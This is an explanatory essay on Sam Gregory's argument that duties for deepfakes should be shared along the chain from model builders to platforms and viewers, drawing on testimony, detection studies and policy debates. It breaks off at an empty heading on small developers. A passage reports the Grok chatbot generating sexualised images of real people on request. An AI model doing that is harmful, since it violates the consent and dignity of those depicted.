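# Sam Gregory's argument for shared responsibility across the AI pipeline

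## Sam Gregory and the record of his argument

Sam Gregory is a human rights advocate and technologist who works on deepfakes and the use of video as evidence of abuse. He argues that everyone who helps make or spread AI-generated media (images, audio and video) should share responsibility for the harm it causes, from the developers of the underlying models to the platforms and news outlets that carry it. He does not think viewers and fact-checkers should bear the burden alone. Gregory calls this "pipeline responsibility" or a "pipeline of responsibility". He set out most of the argument in the second half of 2023, when committees of the US Congress and the UK House of Lords were taking evidence on generative AI.

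In 2000, Gregory joined WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video and technology to defend their rights. He spent 25 years there, the last three and a half as executive director, and WITNESS announced his departure, effective 28 August 2026. He is now a visiting scholar at American University, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor biography, *Sam Gregory*.

In 2018 Gregory launched "Prepare, Don't Panic", WITNESS's initiative on deepfakes. Its staff asked journalists, fact-checkers, rights defenders and technologists in Africa, Brazil, Europe, South East Asia and the United States what threats they saw and what remedies they wanted. The name also expressed a position on how to respond to deepfakes. About eighteen months into the work, in the European Science-Media Hub interview *A scientist's opinion* (2019), Gregory warned that rhetoric about the "end of truth"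 helps people who already claim that you can't believe anything.

He also co-chaired the Threats and Harms Taskforce of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that writes a technical standard for attaching signed data about origin and editing to media. Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC were among its early members. In his testimony, he recommends a kind of technology that he helped to shape. He disclosed the connection to both houses of Congress and said that he did not speak for the coalition.

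### The basic terms

Pipeline responsibility is Gregory's term for distributing accountability among the actors along the AI pipeline, the chain from foundation model to tool, creator, platform or outlet, and audience. For example, a user might want a video of a mayor admitting to a bribe she never took. One company has trained a foundation model, a large general AI model on which other companies build tools and apps, and another company sells a video app that runs on it. The user types a description into the app, downloads the clip and posts it on social media. A local news site picks it up, and a viewer sees it there.

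The clip is synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video made or altered wholly or partly by AI. It is also a deepfake, because it realistically shows a person or event in a way that did not happen. A cartoon from the same app would be synthetic media but not a deepfake. Usage varies, and Gregory used "deepfake technologies" for the whole range of AI techniques that create or manipulate media in *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, his 2023 testimony to the US House of Representatives. A shallowfake is a real video with a misleading caption or a small edit, which needs no AI.

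Provenance is information about how a piece of media was made and changed. If the app followed the C2PA standard, the mayor clip would carry signed provenance data, which users see as Content Credentials. A watermark is a visible or hidden signal in the content that marks it as AI-made. Detection means analyzing media after the fact to judge whether AI made or altered it, and it becomes necessary when the other signals are missing. They may well be missing if the clip came from an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify the model's parameters and so switch off a hidden watermark. People often confuse these terms. In his 2023 Senate testimony, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Gregory complained that "watermarking" had become a catch-all for visible labels, hidden signals and signed metadata.

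Suppose the mayor did take a bribe and someone filmed it. She can call the real video an AI fake, and the advantage she gains is called the liar's dividend. Gregory told the House that dismissing real footage as fake was the most common kind of incident WITNESS found when it analysed claims about deepfakes.

### Before 2023

Gregory was asking technology companies to act well before he spoke of a pipeline. At EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference, he described the deepfakes of the time as "the calm before the storm" and warned that major companies were still a long way from tackling shallowfakes. In June 2021 he published an op-ed in WIRED, *The World Needs Deepfake Experts to Stem This Chaos*. WITNESS later cited it for the point that members of the public had sometimes added to doubts about real footage by running it through online detectors.

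His two 2022 op-eds for The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, still left model developers out of the argument. In June, in *To battle deepfakes, our technologies must track their transformations*, he asked platforms to show provenance signals and to offer reverse image and video search, which finds earlier copies of a picture or clip online. He wanted provenance tools to remain voluntary and allow anonymity, so that someone documenting abuses in Ukraine would not have to publish their name and exact location. He wrote that a law requiring the tools would be "a terrible step in the wrong direction".

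Two months later, in *Shallowfakes are rampant* (2022), Gregory called shallowfakes "centrally" a media literacy problem. Viewers would do the checking, and TikTok, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube would give them the search tools that journalists already used. He doubted that platforms were able or willing to respond well to misinformation around the world, and he criticised an over-reliance on legislation. This position put more of the work on viewers than he would accept a year later, partly because a shallowfake has no AI developer who could share that work.

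The vocabulary may go back to December 2022. In *Synthetic media forces us to understand how media gets made* (2022), a prediction for the journalism site Nieman Lab, Gregory expected provenance technology to meet a media culture of remix, playful editing and built-in AI effects. In both of his 2023 testimonies, he cited that piece in a footnote to a sentence about the "pipelines of AI design, content production and information distribution", which suggests he saw the later argument as growing out of it.

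### From four groups to five

Six documents from June to November 2023 set out Gregory's argument. He signed the two congressional testimonies and co-wrote an op-ed with Raquel Vazquez Llorente, who led WITNESS's law and policy work on emerging technology. The other three are WITNESS's institutional papers, which name no author and appeared while Gregory was executive director. He and Vazquez Llorente are the contacts on the submission to the US President's science advisers and on WITNESS's own copy of its UK evidence, *Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023). The institutional papers can fairly be read as positions he supported, but not as his own writing.

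The earliest document in this record is WITNESS's *Synthetic Media, Generative AI and Deepfakes*, a short list of principles and recommendations from June 2023 for technology companies, lawmakers, platforms and the media. The second of its three principles is to "place firm responsibility across the AI, tech, and information pipeline". WITNESS did not yet say who was in the pipeline. It asked platforms and messaging apps for better tools to explain shallowfakes, and asked the media to stop promoting "spot with your eyes" advice, arguing that it leaves all the responsibility with the consumer.

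On 31 July WITNESS (2023) made a submission to the generative AI working group of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), and here the pipeline acquired members. All actors along it "have a duty to insert safeguards" and to deal with possible harm from their work before it happens. WITNESS named four groups:

- those who research and build foundation models;
- those who commercialise synthetic media tools, such as text-to-image generators;
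- those who create synthetic media;
- those who publish or distribute it, such as media outlets and platforms.

The list did not include viewers, whom WITNESS mentioned only to say that responsibility "cannot be left solely on end-users", no matter how much governments and companies invest in media literacy.

WITNESS asked for disclosure that reveals nothing about the maker's identity, provenance tools that people can decline to use, more research on detection, and reverse image and video search within and across platforms. The request for reverse search came from its experience piloting a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, through which fact-checkers could send suspicious media to forensic experts. Most of the cases they sent turned out to be miscaptioned or crudely edited material that did not require a forensic expert. WITNESS organized its requests by type of technology, however, and apart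 from the platforms' tasks it did not specify which group was responsible for which safeguard.

In its evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 5 September, WITNESS used the same four groups and again wrote of their duties. The committee was studying large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so WITNESS described the model builders as those "building foundational large language models" and the toolmakers as those whose products are built on these models. These descriptions fit only loosely, because image and video generators also use other kinds of model, as Gregory explained to the House two months later. WITNESS asked the UK government to keep personal data out of any provenance requirement unless people chose to include it, and asked governments and companies to support detection research. It also suggested the Partnership on AI's voluntary framework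 for synthetic media as a basis for UK policy.

A week later, on 12 September, Gregory testified before the Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, product safety and data security. He moved the pipeline from second to first among WITNESS's three principles and added people "consuming or using synthetic media in a personal capacity" to the list as a fifth group.

The wording around the addition also changed, in ways that limit the burden on the audience. In the PCAST and Lords papers, the actors "have a duty to insert safeguards"; in the Senate testimony, they "need to be engaged" to ensure disclosure and promote accountability. Viewers can be engaged through readable labels and working tools without being held accountable for a fake. Gregory also said that responsibility should not fall "primarily" on end-users, where WITNESS had earlier written "solely". "Primarily" protects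 viewers more, because it rules out leaving them with most of the work as well as all of it.

He also told the senators that regulators and laws could not deal with the risks without "a pipeline of responsibility across foundation models, developers and deployers of AI models", a deployer being someone who puts an AI system to use. At this point the pipeline was more a principle for judging proposals than a proposal itself, since none of the five policy options he offered assigned duties stage by stage. The options were consultation with affected communities, a rights-based approach to disclosure, a ban on including personal data by default, privacy legislation, and investment in detection and consumer tools.

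The op-ed of 18 October reworked the Senate testimony for legislators. In *Regulating Transparency in Audiovisual Generative AI* (2023), Gregory and Vazquez Llorente repeated the sentence about a pipeline of responsibility and applied the idea to bills then before Congress. They preferred the AI Labeling Act, from Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy, because it gave responsibilities to both developers and third-party providers. But users can easily remove a visible label, often without meaning to deceive, and they warned that if such a law made developers liable for what users do, developers might block whole uses, such as political satire. They advised against a blanket duty to disclose AI use unless legislators had thought it through, and against a legal requirement to attach provenance data to media made without AI.

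On 8 November Gregory testified before the House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. He asked Congress for targeted legislation on non-consensual sexual images, for provenance and disclosure that protect privacy, and for federal support for detection. To support these measures, he also recommended two items of "bigger picture legislation", one on data privacy and one under the heading "Pipeline responsibility". This was the first time the idea had been a named recommendation to Congress.

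The body of the House testimony names the same five groups as the Senate version, but its recommendation omits private creators, news outlets and viewers. It says accountability "should be distributed across technology actors", from foundation models to the designers and deployers of software and apps to the platforms that disseminate content. Gregory seems to have wanted all five groups to take part in disclosure but Congress to hold only the technology companies to account. He did not say so outright, and he did not indicate how much each company should answer for or what penalty it should face. He also softened one demand. In the Senate he had called for "mandatory" documentation, testing before release and outside auditing of models, but in the House he listed the same processes without that word.

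### 2025 and 2026

Gregory restated the idea on 8 July 2025 at the AI for Good Summit, a conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025), he names four things still missing from policy: a pipeline of responsibility, a robust provenance system linked to it, wider access to detection, and clear red lines around uses such as non-consensual sexual images. The pipeline now included the audience again, running "from the model makers to the deployers, to the tools, to the end users". He then said that nobody could blame ordinary people for failing to spot a realistic fake, which fits the reading that viewers share responsibility but do not bear the main part of it.

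At the same event he gave a messier example than the mayor's clip. It began with real footage of a Pikachu running through a protest. People then made AI images of Pikachu at a protest, including one with the Joker and Batman, and later an image of Pikachu running from the police. They also made an AI video. "The creator" in the pipeline can be several people, each working from what came before, so anyone writing a rule that places a duty on creators has to specify which of them it covers.

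On 7 May 2026, while Gregory was still executive director, WITNESS (2026) submitted a paper to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process. WITNESS asked for "meaningful accountability for platforms and developers", for guidelines on downstream transparency and provenance, and for markers that record how someone made a piece of media, not who made it. This is close in substance to the House recommendation, since both place responsibility on technology companies. But the paper names no author and does not use the word "pipeline", so it can hardly be counted as Gregory's own restatement of his argument.

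In his farewell statement that summer, Gregory discussed WITNESS's future, including what he called "the fight for reality in the age of AI", but did not return to the division of duties. WITNESS's statements since 28 August 2026 are the organisation's, not his.

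## Why every stage from model to platform should carry a duty

Gregory argues for shared responsibility largely by elimination. Viewers cannot reliably spot a realistic fake, journalists and fact-checkers often lack detection tools that work, and platforms cannot catch everything by scanning uploads. All of them would do better with a signal about the media's origin, which only someone earlier in the chain can add. He made these claims in 2023, and research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports them, though people spot fakes somewhat better than the titles of some papers suggest.

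### What people can spot

People often asked Gregory how to spot an AI image. He told the Senate that he discouraged tips such as looking for distorted hands or eyes that do not blink, because they rely on "temporary failings of a process" and stop working when a new model fixes the fault. He made a partial exception for video. That November, he told the House that most people still could not make realistic video of a complex scene.

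Text-to-video generators now produce complete scenes from a written description. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 clips of one person speaking, and showed student volunteers a sample along with real clips and other deepfakes. The students recognised 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with about 70% and 75% in two other deepfake collections. They could tell real clips from new fakes better than the researchers' description of 52.6% as "near chance" suggests. They called real clips fake only 24% of the time, so their average score across real and new fake clips was about 64%.

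The results for one generator, LTX 2.3, are more worrying. When it generated clips from the first frame of a real video, students called them fake 25% of the time, almost exactly as often as they called real footage fake. All the clips were silent and five seconds long, so viewers would ordinarily have more information to judge by.

Other recent results vary with the material. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 people averaged 54% on deliberately difficult images. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, lists 17 whose authors were not confident that people could beat chance. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about high-quality fake faces. But participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were as confident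 about the deepfakes as about the real videos, even though they made more mistakes on the deepfakes.

Gregory cited a 2023 finding that listeners spot cloned voices 73% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises a newer experiment in which listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The two experiments used different tasks and voices, so the lower figure does not prove that listeners have got worse.

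People can tell real from fake better than chance on some material, but not well enough to be the main safeguard. According to *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), warning viewers about manipulated content might make them more likely to reject authentic clips without making them any better at catching fakes.

### Who has working detection tools

Gregory told the House that journalists, rights defenders and election officials, who could in principle check content for everyone else, often lacked detection tools. He called this the "detection equity" gap. They also need tools that work in their own language and setting, and the skill to interpret the results.

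WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, which introduces a benchmark for detection tools, draws on two years of cases from its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. In 36% of them, some of the most advanced tools failed to give reliable results. The failure rate on everyday material is probably lower, because fact-checkers sent in cases they already found hard. Almost two-thirds of the cases were audio. One was a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures, and the experts couldn't reach a conclusion because of the recording's low quality, heavy compression and background music. In another case, public tools gave conflicting answers about a viral image of Mexico's President López Obrador with the drug trafficker El Chapo. Advanced tools settled the question, but local journalists rarely have access to them.

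Money explains part of the gap. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and Walker (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and found that paid tools did better than free ones, although all of them struggled, especially with video. Expertise matters too. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) got a simple detector to 81% accuracy on real-world fakes by tuning it better, close to the leading commercial tool's 82%. A newsroom could run a detector like that, but it would need someone to tune it and keep it current.

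Unreliable detection also feeds the liar's dividend, a major reason Gregory does not want to rely on it. If the mayor in the earlier example really did take a bribe, a single wrong result from an online detector may be enough for her to dismiss the evidence as fake. In *At the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (July 2026), WITNESS still raised the loss of trust in authentic information as a central problem.

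Gregory still works on detection. He co-authored *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025), which presents more than 50,000 generated images, videos and audio files for testing detectors.

### What a platform can catch

Gregory told the House that detection was unlikely to exceed 85–90% accuracy, even under the best conditions and with several techniques combined. That is too low for detection to work well on large volumes of content.

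Suppose a platform scans 1,000,000 uploads, 1% of them are synthetic, and its detector correctly classifies 90% of both synthetic and real items. The detector catches 9,000 synthetic items and misses 1,000. It also wrongly flags 99,000 of the 990,000 real items, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Detector accuracy | Synthetic share | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Real items flagged | Flags that are correct |
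|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
| 82% | 1% | 8,200 | 1,800 | 178,200 | 4% |
| 90% | 50% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 90% |

The share of uploads that are synthetic matters most. If half were synthetic, the same detector would be quite useful. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports an estimate by Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, that half of widely viewed online content is fake. That estimate doesn't measure the synthetic share of uploads, because widely viewed content is a small selection of uploads and fakes can be made without AI.

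Ninety percent is also generous for current tools. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial system reached it on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media. The 82% in the table comes from the same collection. Accuracy also means little by itself. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector that always answered "fake" would score 79% on its test set, because 79 of the 100 images are fake. On the imaginary platform, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

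False alarm rates can be far higher than 10%. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve research detectors on real smartphone photos. With their thresholds set on recent AI images, the detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the photos as fake. The test did not include the commercial detectors a large platform would buy, and most of the photos came from older phones.

Newer training data helps detectors. Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on clips from a single recent generator. Its scores on three commercial generators that were not in its training data rose to at least 93, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training on clips from two other generators helped much less, or did harm. The researchers bought their commercial clips through Higgsfield, a website that offers several video generators. Its terms forbid anyone to train a detector on those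 clips, so a company near the start of the chain is directly limiting what others can detect later.

### Why the signal has to start upstream

A platform can avoid most of this guesswork by checking for a signature or watermark, provided that someone put one there. TikTok and the dating app Bumble both said so in case studies for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, media organisations and civil society groups. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) analyses eleven such studies. TikTok wrote that more provenance data or watermarking from model builders would "greatly benefit our detection and labeling efforts". Bumble thought the C2PA standard could solve its problem with fake profile photos, but only with support from the whole industry.

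If toolmakers reliably marked 8,000 of the 10,000 synthetic items in the illustration, the platform could identify those without flagging any real ones. If it then ran its detector on everything else, it would find another 1,800 synthetic items but wrongly flag 99,000 real ones, so fewer than 2% of the detector's flags would be correct. Marking therefore gives the platform a reason to scan less, even though it doesn't make blanket scanning more accurate. The platform could save its detectors and human reviewers for unmarked items that somebody has reason to question. Those would probably include most of the deliberate deceptions, because deceivers have the strongest motive to avoid a mark.

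This shows that developers and toolmakers can help, but not that they have a duty to, and Gregory never spells out why they would. WITNESS's *Submission to USA President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023) comes closest to an explanation when it asks everyone in the pipeline to address "the harms their work can bring". On that view, a company owes safeguards because its product contributes to the harm, not just because it is well placed to prevent it.

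### The duties at each stage

Gregory's testimonies mostly leave open how duties should be divided. For that, he refers to the Partnership on AI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media, a voluntary framework from February 2023, which he credits with "a useful breakdown" of responsibility for disclosure. The framework addresses builders of the technology, creators, and distributors. WITNESS helped shape it and, in a February 2023 blog post, gave its own examples of what each group could do to make provenance work.

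| Stage | What Gregory asks for | What WITNESS's post and the Partnership on AI add |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Documentation, testing before release, outside audits, human rights impact assessments, durable machine-readable marking | Records of where training data came from |
| Tools | Provenance data on how AI was used, with no personal data by default | Moderation at the moment of creation |
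| Creators | Disclosure, as a legal requirement only in "certain very specific cases" | Labels on creative work, consent from real people depicted, no malicious tampering with metadata |
| Platforms and outlets | Signals that viewers can read, tools for seeing hidden ones | A way for viewers to explore a file's history |
| Audiences | Media literacy, as something people choose to use | Public education, with no duty on viewers |

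The largest added duty is for toolmakers to moderate content. Leibowicz and Cardona recommend that builders and creators do this too, instead of leaving it all to distributors. Synthesia, which makes AI video software, checks what its customers are making before they can post it. It sorts requests into obviously harmful, obviously harmless and a "gray zone", and has stopped misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency. The Canadian broadcaster CBC decided against using AI to hide a news source's identity, partly because the software provider did not take responsibility for such content decisions.

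Upstream moderation can block satire as well as deception, a drawback Gregory had already warned about. OpenAI's image generator, for example, refused to depict public figures such as Barack Obama. The benefits are harder to judge because the organisations wrote their own case studies, and Leibowicz and Cardona say only that early moderation "possibly" reduces what reaches audiences. They also acknowledge that the Partnership could require its supporters to write a case study but could not require them to follow the framework.

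### A cloned voice along the chain

Suppose someone clones a mayor's voice to fake a recording about a bribe. If the model developer has built a watermark into everything the model produces, every later stage can check for it. If not, the voice-cloning app can still attach signed provenance data and refuse obvious impersonation. If the app does neither, it produces an ordinary audio file, and nobody later in the pipeline can restore the missing information.

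A disclosure rule will not do much to stop someone who clones the mayor's voice to deceive people. It is more useful with an honest satirist, whose clip may later be shared without the context that shows it is a joke. The person cloning the mayor's voice will probably strip the signed data before posting the clip, but a watermark in the audio may survive, which is one reason Gregory wants both.

Then the clip reaches a platform. If the platform discards the signals, or keeps them but doesn't show them to listeners, the work of the developer and the app is wasted. A local radio station might then broadcast an excerpt over music without checking it. By that point, a forensic expert may be unable to reach a conclusion, like those who examined the Nigerian recording. Listeners, at the end of the chain, have only a familiar voice to judge by.

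A failure early in the chain therefore does more damage than one near the end. This supports Gregory's view that viewers should not carry most of the burden, but it also suggests that the duties should not be equal. Only developers and toolmakers can create the signal that platforms and outlets then preserve, show or lose.

### Limits on the duties

In both testimonies, Gregory wants provenance data to leave out the maker's identity, because governments could use names for surveillance and some people, such as survivors of domestic violence, have good reason to stay anonymous. The data on the fake bribery recording, for example, would not identify the person behind it. Because this limit makes creators harder to hold to account, more of the practical burden falls on companies.

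Gregory also kept his earlier condition that provenance tools stay optional for media made without AI, and asked that people be able to redact sensitive details. A witness filming police violence should not have to use a particular camera or app to be believed. But when the tools are optional, viewers can learn very little from a missing signal, because the clip could be an ordinary phone recording or a fake from a tool that adds no marks.

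Gregory does not want anyone to treat a label as proof that content is trustworthy or deceptive. He warned both committees that a citizen journalist could lose credibility for not using provenance tools, while a foreign state broadcaster could gain it by using them. The broadcaster's provenance data may be accurate even if its journalism is unreliable. An AI label is not evidence of deceit either, since most people who make synthetic media have no malicious purpose.

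### What kind of responsibility

"Responsibility" could mean a moral duty, a rule about disclosure, or legal liability for harm. Gregory and WITNESS use it in all three ways.

The "duty to insert safeguards" in WITNESS's submission to the president's advisers is most naturally read as a moral duty, since the submission names no law that would impose it. WITNESS wrote in its blog post that the Partnership on AI framework "is not a legal framework" and that legislation and enforcement would still be necessary.

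When Gregory lists the five groups in his testimonies, he is mainly discussing responsibility for disclosure, meaning who has to help the public learn how AI contributed to a piece of media. He does not list the "very specific cases" in which the law should require disclosure, though he mentions that visible labels can be useful in election advertising.

The House recommendation comes closest to liability, since it proposes legislation on accountability. But Gregory does not say who could sue or how a court should divide blame between a model developer and an app, and in an op-ed with Vazquez Llorente three weeks earlier he had warned against making developers liable for what users do. He wants companies to have duties but does not want them to set the terms. He had told the Senate that risk-based regulation can "transfer a lot of responsibility to the private sector", by which he seems to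 have meant the power to decide what counts as a risk.

The evidence on detection gives lawmakers a good reason to require signals and to make platforms preserve them. It does not settle who should pay if every company fulfills its duty, the recording carries a clear label, and the mayor still loses the election. Answering that question would require a theory of fault and causation, which Gregory does not offer.

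## Who else might carry the duty, and the objections

Gregory assigns responsibility to many groups, while others have offered lawmakers simpler answers. Some would put the main duty on platforms, and some on the people who misuse AI tools. Two trade associations that testified alongside Gregory in the Senate wanted to divide the duty between the companies that develop AI and those that use it. Each of these answers makes it easier to identify who failed when a fake does harm, which Gregory's argument leaves vague.

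### Platforms

A platform can see the fake video of the mayor, measure how far it has spread and take it down, whichever tool made it. Regulators also know where to find a large platform, while the person who posted the clip may be anonymous. WebPurify's *Detecting Deepfakes & AI Content* (2023), an interview with Gregory published by a content moderation company, reports a US survey in which 70% of respondents said platforms were responsible for detecting and removing harmful AI-generated content. Only half were confident platforms could do it.

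Gregory replied that he was "cautious about saying platforms have all the responsibility". He said that neither detection nor provenance signals worked reliably at the scale of the internet, and that commercial detectors failed even when an image had only been cropped or saved at low resolution. He also said that platforms moderate unevenly around the world. Communities he had worked with had seen platforms remove posts that made sense in context and leave up posts that should have been removed. If platforms had to remove whatever a detector flagged as fake, those communities would probably suffer most from the mistakes.

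He still expected platforms to tell users what they knew about AI's part in a piece of content, and to keep well-resourced human moderators who understand local context. He treated their duty to find material such as child sexual abuse images as a separate matter that doesn't depend on whether AI made the material.

After the Senate hearing, Senator Brian Schatz asked the witnesses in writing what role platforms should play. Gregory answered that it was unrealistic to put the burden of detection solely on platforms, and that model developers would have to help by agreeing on shared standards.

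This reply works well against the view that platforms should do everything, but less well against the view that they should do most of it. If a woman reports a sexual image of herself that she never agreed to, the platform can remove it without using a detector to find out how it was made. The platform-first view is therefore strongest for content that is unlawful whatever its origin, and weakest for something like the mayor's clip, where the right response depends on whether the recording is real.

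### People who misuse the tools

In March 2024 Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, testified before the House subcommittee that had heard Gregory four months earlier. He argued in *Testimony of Carl Szabo* (2024) that laws against fraud, defamation, harassment and election interference already cover most malicious deepfakes. He wanted the authorities to enforce those laws against offenders and Congress to fill only specific gaps.

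Szabo's main example was a set of robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. Pindrop, a voice authentication company, compared the recording with samples from more than 120 speech generators and concluded, with over 99% confidence, that it came from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs then found and suspended the account responsible, while state and federal authorities investigated. Szabo took this as proof that existing law and voluntary cooperation work. But they worked here because the toolmaker's output was recognisable and its customers had accounts it could suspend. A caller running an open-weight voice model at home would have had no such account.

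Lisinska and Castro make a related case in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, published in December 2024 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They argue that a mandatory label for all AI content would be impractical, easy to defeat and badly aimed, since it would not stop disinformation or deepfakes. They prefer targeted measures against each harm, media literacy campaigns and voluntary C2PA labels for all content, whether made by people or AI. The centre's parent organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, made much the same argument to the Senate in September 2023.

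Gregory did not answer either group directly, but he partly agrees with them. He told the Senate there was room for specific laws on non-consensual sexual images, AI-generated child abuse material and perhaps political advertising. He too opposes a blanket labelling rule, though unlike Lisinska and Castro he would let the law require disclosure in certain cases. He also disagrees with the parent organisation about metadata. Its Senate statement suggested including the author, date and location, whereas Gregory wants to leave out the maker's identity.

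His Senate testimony also suggests a broader reply. In it Gregory distinguished four kinds of harm from generative AI:

- accidental harm, as when a system invents false information;
- misuse, such as cloning a voice for a scam;
- supply-chain harm, such as bias in the training data or the use of people's work without consent;
- structural harm, meaning a general loss of trust in information.

Prosecuting offenders deals with misuse but does little about the other three, because often nobody has committed an offence. A politician who dismisses a real video as fake, for example, may not have used an AI tool.

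### Grok and the nudification ban

Around the start of 2026, users of the social media platform X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress or sexualise photographs of real people, and Grok often did. One company, xAI, owned the model, chatbot and platform. Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, blamed users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In October, a column in The Irish Times' *AI deepfakes* (2026) instead blamed the companies that had enabled such images, "intentionally or not".

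In January 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and the European Commission also opened investigations into X under their laws on online platforms. That month X said it had restricted Grok's editing of images of real people. The company could thus change the tool itself, which prosecutors could not have done by pursuing users one at a time.

The case also shows how little a law aimed only at misusers might reach. Szabo attached a model bill on sexual deepfakes to his testimony. It would let victims sue a person who distributed such an image "with intent to coerce, harass, or intimidate", so someone who did it as a joke could argue that the law did not apply. It would also exempt any image with a clear notice that it did not record a real event, so a labelled fake nude of a real woman would be lawful under the bill even if she had not consented. Finally, the bill would shield platforms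 from liability for information that someone else provided. A court would have to decide whether that covers a picture the platform's own chatbot generated at a user's request.

The European Union took a different approach and banned "nudification" tools. According to *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban has applied since 2 December. The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse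 material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU ban on AI nudification apps depends on consent, so neither a label nor a harmless motive is a defence. It also requires providers of general-purpose tools to build in adequate safeguards against the banned material, for example through safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). This is close to what Gregory means by upstream responsibility.

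NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but the report points to a gap in Gregory's list, which includes those who distribute synthetic media but not the app stores, search engines and web hosts that help people find the tools. If a toolmaker ignores a ban, those companies may be the only ones a regulator can reach.

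xAI owned the model, the chatbot and the platform, so the Grok case is less useful for working out how to divide duties among several companies. It does show that the duties remain distinct under a single owner. xAI had to decide what the model could produce, which requests the chatbot would accept and what the platform would leave up, and it could have prevented harm at any of those points.

### Developers and deployers

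Victoria Espinel, who headed the business software association BSA, wanted Congress to place separate obligations on developers and deployers of AI. Espinel told the Senate hearing that the two groups know different things about a system and can take different steps to reduce its risks. A developer can describe its training data, while a bank that uses the system can see how the system made loans in practice and whether it treated part of the community worse.

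Espinel and Gregory agreed that Congress should act, that both developers and deployers should have duties, and that people should know when AI has generated an image. Both also supported the work on C2PA. They disagreed about which systems the law should cover. Espinel wanted risk management programmes and annual impact assessments for high-risk systems, meaning those that determine whether someone gets things like housing, a job, credit or healthcare. A video generator does not do this, so the app behind the mayor's clip would fall outside her main proposal. Gregory thought high-risk uses of synthetic media were hard to define in advance, because the risk depends on the context and on who is targeted.

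Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, also wanted the law to allocate responsibilities according to each company's role. He supported an open provenance standard and wanted developers and deployers to share information. But he wrote that disclosure "should be the responsibility of the deployer". The developer would only have to make sure that its terms of sale did not forbid disclosure.

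Strayer disagrees with Gregory most clearly on this point. Under Strayer's rule, the company running the video app would have to label the mayor's clip, but the company that built the underlying model would not have to add a watermark. If someone cropped out the label, the platform might have no other signal to find. Strayer also objected to drafts of the EU AI Act that regulated foundation models as a class. He thought the Act should cover a foundation model only when someone used it for a high-risk purpose, whereas Gregory wanted mandatory documentation for foundation models and testing before release.

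The trade associations have one advantage over Gregory. They attach each duty to a defined role, so a court or regulator can check whether the company in that role has fulfilled it. But their two roles are too few for synthetic media, because neither describes a platform that carries a clip made elsewhere or a newsroom that broadcasts it.

### Open-weight models

Senator John Hickenlooper, who chaired the Senate hearing, asked Gregory about a case in which changing a single line of open-source code had removed an image watermark. This gap in watermarking is large because open-source models are widely used. In their 2023 op-ed, Gregory and Vazquez Llorente cited an estimate that people had already made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories.

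To make watermarks harder to remove, Gregory suggested that legislators look at watermarking in the training data or the model itself, and at laws requiring people to keep the watermark even in open-source versions. The op-ed mentions Stable Signature, a Meta research project that builds the watermark into the image model, so there is no separate line of code to delete. Another witness, Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University, went further and wanted Congress to require watermarks and tools for detecting them for both open-source and closed-source models.

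These measures would make removal harder but would not prevent it. A skilled person who has the model's parameters can train it further, which may weaken the mark. A law against removing the mark would be useful against companies that host the model or build products on it, but not against an anonymous user. Marks in training data would not help with models that already exist.

Gregory did not want to restrict open models altogether. He told Hickenlooper that they let outside researchers look for bias and adapt systems to languages and places that large companies neglect. He also acknowledged that people can fine-tune them to make non-consensual sexual images. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who relies on marking alone, but is weaker against Gregory, who also wants detection.

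### Small developers

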